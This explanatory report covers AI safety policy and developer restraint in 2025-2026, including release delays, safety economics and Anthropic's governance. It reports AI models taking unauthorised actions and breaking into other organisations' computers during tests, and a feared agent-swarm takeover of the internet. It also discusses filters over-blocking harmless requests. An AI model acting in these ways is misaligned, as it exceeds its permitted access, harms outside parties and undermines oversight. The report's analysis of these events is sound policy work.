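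Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. As of 4 December, there was no clear consensus on which of these ideas would reach a final bill, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### The White House accord

President Trump has mostly opposed binding federal and state rules. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Although an executive order cannot repeal a state law, political pressure can stop a bill from passing. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Republican bill requiring safety plans and incident reports was "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill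 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate.

On 29 September Trump signed a voluntary accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the reports and make sure problems are fixed.

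The outside audit goes beyond what SB 53 requires. But the accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and none of its four layers calls for a company to withhold a model. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Earlier that day he had promised that the government would not limit AI's development, although his Commerce Department had limited it in June.

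According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation they passed. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override a veto of an approval rule, up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them.

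## Have safety concerns delayed or limited releases?

Developers have held back powerful models on safety grounds several times since 2019, usually for weeks or months. They have also released models after rushed testing, or published safety results weeks after launch. No Western law requires them to wait for approval, so the companies made nearly all of these decisions themselves, and outsiders often have only the company's own account of the reasons.

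| Model | What the developer held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | The full-size weights | Nearly nine months | Fake news, spam and impersonation |
| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Public release | About seven months or more | Safety testing and research |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025) | The launch | Almost a week | Possible help with biological weapons |
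| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | General access | At most 15 weeks, until Fable 5 | Hacking ability |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | The rollout | Successor out within about seven weeks | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, 2026) | Training data on cyberattacks | No delay | Misuse |
| Anthropic's next model (2026) | The start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Theft of the weights, and alignment |

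### GPT-2 and the first Claude

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared people would use the full model to write fake news and spam or impersonate others. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

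OpenAI probably lost very little by the delay, since it had no product to sell. Anyone could check when the weights went online, but it was much harder to check how dangerous the model was. In August two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing, so OpenAI's caution protected the public for six months at most. Releasing a model in stages lets a developer look for misuse of a weak version before publishing a strong one, but this stops working once somebody else builds the strong version.

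Anthropic's delayed release of its first Claude is a more expensive but less certain case. TIME estimated that the delay cost billions of dollars, but that estimate relies on hindsight. OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a "research preview" and did not expect it to become so popular, and Anthropic in 2022 was a small research company that would have struggled to serve millions of people. In March 2023, Anthropic also gave a slightly different reason for the delay than TIME did. It said it had put safety research on Claude ahead of a public release, and had begun to deploy the model once the gap between it and publicly available systems had narrowed. By that account, Anthropic waited to avoid pushing the field forward, not because Claude had failed a safety test, and a rival's launch then removed most of the reason to wait.

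### Claude Mythos Preview

Fable 5, the first model of Mythos Preview's class to go on general release, came out 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. That figure overstates the delay, because any developer spends some time testing and finishing a model before selling it. The gap is nine weeks when counted from the April announcement of restricted access. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critical account of the company.

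Anthropic's stated reason for restricting Mythos has some outside support. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in practice. Tech Trenches notes that an unauthorised group got around the restriction and reached the model on the day Anthropic announced it.

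This is the best-documented case of a frontier developer giving up sales for safety. Anthropic named a specific ability as its concern, the model had obvious buyers, and OpenAI was close behind. But nobody outside the company can say how much revenue it lost. A very large model is expensive to run, and a company short of chips might prefer a few dozen partners to millions of subscribers for a while. The government later forced Fable 5 off the market for 18 days in June, which is a different kind of case because the company did not choose it.

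### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese developer Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit its hacking ability, and released the model on 23 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the released model kept about five sixths of the gain it would otherwise have made.

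The method suits a company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot did on 4 November. Anyone with enough computing power can check whether the released model scores about 81%. But the 90.5% comes from a version that only Moonshot has, so outsiders can't confirm how much capability the company gave up. The commercial cost was probably small, since few customers choose a general-purpose model for its ability to attack computers. The reduction in danger may have been small too, since the public still received a model far better at hacking than the one before it.

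### Pauses after the break-ins

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found three break-ins by its own models after reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Both companies then paused some training.

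Anthropic's pause was narrow. The company stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and suspended the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work.

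Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to an open letter from July. In the letter, 1,224 employees of frontier developers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the option of a slowdown and did not ask for one to begin. The break-ins are a more likely cause of the pauses, because Anthropic suspended the kind of training and testing most closely connected with them. Both companies asked METR to review what had happened.

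On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. It said it had to weigh the model's greater capability against its unauthorised behaviour. Stopping a launch under way is expensive and embarrassing, so this is fairly good evidence that safety staff could influence a release. The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was public by mid-November. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether it fixed the behaviour, reduced it or decided to accept it.

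### The September call to slow down

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued for two reasons that developers should improve their models' capabilities more slowly. First, he wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. Second, the Hugging Face attack convinced him that a more capable swarm of agents with similarly poor alignment could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

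Amodei had thought earlier proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive people in any significant way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about aligning later ones. He now thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger.

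Amodei's essay proposed three steps: each developer would admit outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, so the essay did not delay any model. Amodei said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay.

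Rivals quickly agreed. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and he promised to admit outside evaluators too. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the call but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would protect the public from misuse but would not address Amodei's first worry, because a company could keep using the withheld model to build the next one.

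Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, but the US and Chinese governments, the two that matter most, did not. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins, while China's leadership called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Their refusal blocked the third step and made the second harder, since some coordination between competitors needs government help to be legal.

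In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), David Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but doubts that Amodei can see past his own interests. He points out that Amodei was worried enough to write the essay but not to delay Anthropic's share offering. A company could sell shares while slowing its research, but new shareholders add pressure for fast growth, and Anthropic could have postponed the sale. Karpf also objects to the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because banks listen to supervisors when a regulator can punish them, and METR has no power to punish anyone.

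### The November delay

On 30 November Amodei announced three restrictions. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for capabilities research.

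Anthropic said it was delaying pretraining to improve alignment and better protect the model weights from theft, and that no incident had prompted the delay. It was setting up new computing systems for these improvements and moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security projects, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, WSOC-TV reported.

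Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, according to the median estimate from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The forecasters think this is a slight underestimate. At that rate, Anthropic has to put off pretraining for two to three weeks to delay dangerous capabilities by one day. The effect is so small because staff can still run smaller experiments, improve training methods and work with existing models in the meantime, so the later run uses better methods.

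Both judgements can be right, because a six-week delay can erase much of a company's lead over a rival while barely changing when somebody builds a dangerous system. The 2-to-3-day estimate also doesn't account for Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay. If the company uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could reduce risk considerably even if it doesn't postpone dangerous systems at all.

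The 14-day wait would do more to slow progress if Anthropic keeps it up. The AI Futures Project estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasters' model and estimates that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A longer wait has less effect than one might expect because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse than the new one. These figures all depend on a speculative model of how AI improves itself and are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

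Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants development to stop, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Dario Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). The comparison is fair if the goal is to avoid building superintelligence before anyone knows how to control it. But Amodei described the proposed wait as a first small step, and a company can learn from a short trial whether the rule is workable.

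The pause in general releases may cost Anthropic the most, but outsiders know the least about it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei wrote of "costly delays" and that the company had continued to release models in recent months. The latest, Fable 5.2, went on sale three weeks before the announcement. Outsiders cannot estimate the lost sales because they don't know which model Anthropic is holding back or when it would otherwise have launched.

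If a company that delays a release loses mostly customers, other American companies would probably gain them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies hold back releases, Chinese developers also have fewer new models to learn from. American companies might therefore lose some revenue but little of their lead over China if the whole industry delayed, though a company that delays alone can still fall behind its American competitors.

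### Who can check the schedule?

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic wrote the plan, announced the change and will decide when the security work is good enough. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and be spending the time and computing power on post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that faking such a public promise would probably provoke a whistleblower.

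Better evidence comes from Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, which disclosed that the company had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements to investors, so Tech Trenches accepts that the schedule really changed. The filing also shows that Anthropic had made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei presented it in an essay about slowing the industry. That timing makes it less likely that Anthropic was responding to anything that happened in November.

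Embedded evaluators could check such claims with the right access. Six METR staff have what Anthropic calls "employee-like" access and could presumably find out when a large training run starts. Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a record of it. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research, which is forbidden during the wait, and what counts as safety research, which is allowed.

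In METR's first major study at Anthropic, four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published report, saying that it would help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The reason is believable, but readers have to trust METR's conclusion without seeing much of the evidence for it. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* adds that evaluators have not received everything an employee could see, because Anthropic and OpenAI both have trade secrets to protect.

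### Rushed tests and late reports

Several developers have also rushed safety work to meet a launch date. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's staff had compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date in May, and that the company had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's newer models had only days, while one person who tested GPT-4 had been given six months. OpenAI attributed the change to more efficient methods, including automated tests. Automation can save time, but testers discover some dangerous abilities only after working with a model for a while.

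Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. Google had labelled the release experimental, but the public could use the model. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the delay as part of a wider pattern of broken promises and corner-cutting. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its safety document six weeks later, on 20 August.

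Google could have finished its tests before the launch and been slow to write them up, so a late report does not prove that the tests were late or careless. But customers and outside researchers could not tell at the time whether the tests had been finished, and a report published after millions of people have begun using a model cannot inform the decision to release it.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger ASL-3 protections. Its 2023 policy had promised to define the next danger level, ASL-4, before such a release, but according to Obsolete, Anthropic did not keep that promise. It had dropped the commitment from its policy two months earlier. Anthropic did add costly protections before the launch, so it broke a promise about planning but did not ignore a dangerous test result.

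### What a delay can prove

A frontier model can be late for many reasons other than safety, such as disappointing training results, late chip deliveries, or a decision to cut running costs first. Anthropic had planned to release Claude Opus 3.5 in 2024, but by November of that year Amodei would say only that it would arrive "at some point", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*. Anthropic gave no safety reason, and the next Opus model it released was Claude Opus 4. If the company had mentioned extra safety testing, the delay would now look like a sacrifice for safety, and outsiders could not easily have disproved that.

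A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from a single delay can be. Suppose a careless company delays 30% of its models for technical or commercial reasons, and a careful one delays 40% because it sometimes stops for safety as well. Someone who thinks a company equally likely to be either, and then sees one delay, should raise the probability that it is careful only from 50% to 57%:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57

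An on-time release is also weak evidence of a company's caution, because a careful company and a careless one will both go ahead if the tests find nothing alarming. Cases in which the tests look bad and waiting is expensive are more useful.

Safety concerns nearly delayed or limited the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In February 2025, safety staff warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing launches at the time, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $61 billion. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says that Amodei told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, the team decided that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it. The episode shows that a safety warning could hold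 up a launch at a bad time for the company, but not what Anthropic would have done if the tests had confirmed the team's fears.

The public record is also incomplete in a way that probably favours the companies. A developer has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look responsible, but no reason to announce that it cut a test short. Critics suspect that some announcements of delays are mainly publicity. The Washington Post and the Financial Times learned about OpenAI's shortened tests from people who knew about them, and similar cases may well have gone unreported.

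### Waiting when ahead

Developers have been most willing to wait when they had a lead. OpenAI was ahead with GPT-2, as Anthropic was with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's newest model was roughly level with OpenAI's best when the company announced the November delay. Google and xAI published their late reports while trying to catch up. GPT-4o fits this pattern less well because OpenAI was a leader in 2024, though it launched the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is an exception in the other direction. With so few cases this is only a tendency, but it would be expected if competition limits how much safety work a company feels able to do.

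The reasons for waiting have also become more concrete. In 2019 OpenAI was worried about misuse it had not yet seen. By 2026 Anthropic had a model that could break into major operating systems, and OpenAI's agents had attacked a real company. Developers responded to these dangers by restricting access, adding filters or postponing a step. None of the delays in the table led a company to stop building more capable models. OpenAI came closest to abandoning a finished frontier model with GPT-6.1 Astra, and it released a successor within about seven weeks.

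## Does safety help or hurt sales?

Safety tends to help sales when the paying customer also benefits, as with a model that makes fewer mistakes or keeps data secret. It can hurt sales when most of the benefit goes to other people. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic began storing business customers' conversations to catch hackers, and many of those customers declined to use its newest model.

### What a safety measure is worth to a company

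A company that cares only about profit compares the cost of a safety measure with what the company itself gains. Suppose a new filter would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million to society. If the company would pay for only a tenth of the damage, and victims and taxpayers would bear the rest, the filter is worth $10 million to the company, plus any sales profit it adds or minus any it loses.

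If *H* is the harm, *p* the reduction in its probability, *k* the share of the damage that the company pays, *S* the effect on profit from sales and *C* the cost, the company buys the measure when

*k* × *p* × *H* + *S* > *C*

Suppose the filter costs $30 million.

| Effect on profit from sales | Company's gain before the cost | Does the company buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | No |
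| Attracts customers worth $25 million | $35 million | Yes |
| Annoys customers and loses $5 million | $5 million | No |

Society would want the filter in all three cases, but the company buys it in only one. It would also pay $30 million for a safety badge that prevented no accidents if the badge brought in $35 million.

How much of a harm a company pays for depends on the law and on the size of the harm. Ordinary harms can be expensive. Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But a company can't pay more than it is worth. If an accident did $10 trillion of damage and bankrupted a company worth $1.5 trillion, the owners would bear at most 15% of the loss. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports Anthropic's warning that even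 the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically, as thezvi remarks. An investor choosing between them can therefore ignore that possibility.

A company also has no financial reason to count the benefits of its safety work to competitors. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. If the hypothetical accident would cost rivals another $1 billion, the filter would be worth $10 million to them, and they would get that benefit without paying for it. A developer might therefore refuse to buy the filter if its rivals didn't, but still support a law requiring every developer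 to buy one.

### What buyers can check

A bank can test a model's reliability by running it on a thousand old loan files and counting the mistakes. Its security staff can ask where the data goes and who holds the encryption keys. But the bank can do little to check whether the model makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping to cause a catastrophe, and a safer one has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The chance that nothing has gone wrong after ten years is about 99% for the first model and 99.9% for the second, so customers would almost certainly have had the same experience with both. This makes safety what economists call a credence good, which is something whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it. Outside audits can help, but a bank buying a model has little reason to pay much extra for protection that mostly benefits people who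 aren't the bank's customers.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that looks for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons, and includes more than a dozen endorsements from businesses. Most praise the control customers will have over their own data, and none mentions biological weapons. Anthropic presumably chose the quotations to reassure worried customers, so they suggest what it thinks will persuade other buyers but are not a fair sample of what buyers care about.

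### Evidence that safety sells

Dario Amodei has argued that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that such models are also needed to avoid disaster (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). Anthropic wrote in its prospectus for investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI (Wang and Soni, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, 2026).

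Amodei is probably right about control, because an agent that deletes a customer's files is both a safety concern and a bad product. But control is only part of safety, since an obedient model will also follow harmful instructions.

Market share is limited evidence that safety helps sales, because other factors also affect it. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) reported that Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models, the largest share of any company, and was widely seen as a safer alternative to its rivals. But Anthropic had also focused on businesses from early on, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) largely credited for its lead, and it had a popular coding product. ChatGPT was still the dominant choice for personal use. A good survey would ask buyers how much less they would have paid for the same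 model from a company with a worse safety record. Few independent surveys do this, and most claims about what buyers want come from people who sell to them.

*Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) argues that safety is now a constraint on Anthropic, not a lasting competitive advantage, and that the company will most likely lose ground to less constrained competitors. The evidence since then is mixed. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which thezvi considers disappointing by the company's standards, and OpenAI's Astra impressed customers. But thezvi also judged Anthropic's next model, Opus 5.5, clearly the best available when it came out. By that judgment, Anthropic's safety work had not kept it out of the lead for long.

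A reputation for safety may help recruitment more than sales. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of it, according to The State of AI, and Jan Leike moved there after leaving OpenAI with complaints about OpenAI's priorities. It can also backfire. Coxon resigned within the year and publicly accused Anthropic of acting irresponsibly, and the accusation probably attracted more attention because the company had promised more. These are only two people, and many of Anthropic's other employees may have come for the pay or the work.

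### The 30-day rule

The best test so far of whether customers will accept inconvenience for safety began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic ended zero data retention for its most capable models, starting with Fable 5. Under zero data retention agreements, Anthropic had deleted some businesses' conversations immediately. It began keeping them for 30 days instead.

Developers have a good safety reason to keep conversations for a time, because deleting each one immediately makes two kinds of misuse hard to notice. An attacker can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single conversation looks dangerous, or reword a blocked request hundreds of times until one version gets through.

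Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models and that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them.

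Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI did not follow, and in August it announced zero retention for approved businesses using its most capable models.

Less than a month later, Anthropic announced a compromise, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Businesses still have to keep conversations for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's software scans the stored data and alerts both the customer and Anthropic if it finds signs of an attack, but Anthropic can't read the conversation. The company began rolling out an early version on 23 November.

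The new system should work well when a hacker has stolen a business's passwords, because the business wants to know. It works less well when the customer is the attacker, because the details then go to the person Anthropic is trying to catch. The system therefore keeps most of the benefit to customers but loses some of the benefit to everyone else. Anthropic also promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the system was ready, which meant suspending a safeguard with no replacement in place.

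Anthropic had thought the original rule worth imposing, and changed it after customers objected and its main rival offered them an alternative. Even so, the compromise, which more than 100 customers helped design, may well be better engineered than the original rule. Large banks are unlikely to be hackers, and monitoring that customers accept may catch more attacks than stricter monitoring that drives them to another developer.

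The lost revenue is hard to estimate. thezvi mentions the retention rule as one possible reason for slower third-quarter growth, along with several unpopular Opus models, strong competition and the time of year.

### Refusals and delays

Filters also reduce sales when they block harmless requests, as Fable 5's biology filters did. Even an accurate filter can block many more harmless requests than dangerous ones. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter catches every dangerous request but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it blocks 100 dangerous ones and 999 harmless ones, so about ten of every eleven blocks are mistakes. Anthropic has not published how many customers it lost this way, but CX Today quotes the company as responding to feedback on "price, data retention, and safeguards".

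Waiting to release a model can be much more expensive. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that new models increase customers' use and therefore its revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. Its revenue in the third quarter was about $16.8 billion, or $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would raise that by 10%, each week of delay would cost about $130 million in revenue. The lost profit would be smaller, because serving customers is expensive, but a company that counted only the $10 million in the invented example would not wait even a week.

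### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's terms with the US Defense Department banned the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Dubach reports that the department wanted to renegotiate these limits and Anthropic refused. In late February 2026 the department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*.

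On 26 March a federal judge, Rita Lin, granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, which restricts what the government can do while the case continues. She called the government's treatment of the company "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", meaning that officials had punished it for speaking publicly. A judgment on 27 August also found that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

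Anthropic had little revenue directly at stake, since government contracts made up less than 1% of its sales. *The Filing* (thesythesis.ai) puts the Pentagon contract at $200 million, and Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33.24 billion. Even if the government had paid the full $200 million in those nine months, it would have been about 0.6% of revenue.

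The label threatened Anthropic more than the lost contract did, because it could have driven away other companies that sell to the military. Anthropic's total revenue shows no such damage. It was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026). Revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute, or the publicity might have attracted customers who admired the refusal.

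Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is good evidence that the company will risk a fight with a powerful customer over how that customer uses its models, but weaker evidence that it would give up a large part of its revenue. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of that revenue, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Anthropic held firm against the Pentagon but compromised on data retention with businesses that mattered much more to its sales. The demands differed, though, because the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to relax a ban, while many of the businesses could accept monitoring if they kept the data themselves.

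### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. Statements in the prospectus carry more weight than those in a blog post because of the threat of legal penalties. But the law also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, since investors who were warned have a weaker case if they later sue. Companies don't normally say how likely each risk is.

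The risk section fills 93 of the 335 pages. Boston 25 News compares this with 38 pages for SpaceX, which owns xAI. The extra length probably reflects both greater candour and more cautious lawyers. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Anthropic warned investors that safety failures could reduce its revenue. The New Republic reports that the company might have to withdraw or retrain a model already on sale "at significant expense". NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* adds that a failure to manage safety could damage the company's brand and results. Anthropic acknowledged that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

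Anthropic also warned about the cost of safety measures. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that pursuing its public purpose might lead the company to delay or abandon opportunities, even when this hurts shareholders in the near term. The Straits Times quotes a stronger warning from a draft, that decisions might conflict with Anthropic's "short, medium or long-term financial interests". Anthropic also lists its data retention rule among the business risks.

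These warnings are more informative than the hopeful line about the market rewarding safety, which begins "We believe". A sincere belief that turns out to be wrong is much harder to sue over than a false statement of fact. Together, the passages commit Anthropic to very little, because it has warned investors both that it could spend heavily on safety and lose money and that it could spend too little and cause an accident.

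thezvi reads the filing as playing down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. thezvi also notes that the core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. That plan makes restraint look very expensive. On the other hand, the same filing disclosed that Anthropic had chosen to delay training its next model, so the company did tell investors about at least one actual cost.

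### Who controls the company

Public shareholders cannot force Anthropic to spend less on safety. Its seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through Founder LLC, and any four of them can decide how it votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. They have this control even though, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports, each owns only about 3.2% of the ordinary Class A shares after the listing.

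The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the company's board. The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, but the directors it chooses presumably could. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its board must balance shareholders' interests against the company's stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects.

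The trust's power has limits. According to a paper that Fortune (2026) described in June, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement. According to thezvi, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust under the structure in the public filing. Employees vote on these special matters largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. thezvi also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, not for AI safety in particular.

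This arrangement lets the founders put safety ahead of profit, but gives them no financial reason to. Amodei's shares and options were worth about $29 billion at the closing price on 3 December, so a 10% fall would cost nearly $3 billion, though Amodei has pledged 80% of this wealth to charity. A low share price could also make it harder to raise money and attract staff. SAN suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot, analysts might criticise Anthropic for being slow and "too safe". The founders' votes would let them ignore this criticism, but would also let them abandon a safety measure that investors liked.

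### The November listing

Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, in the largest initial public offering on record. The sale raised about $81.3 billion, or $93.5 billion after the banks exercised their option to sell more shares, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Enter Nasdaq-100 Alongside December Reconstitution* (2026). Technology companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google bought another $26 billion of shares privately.

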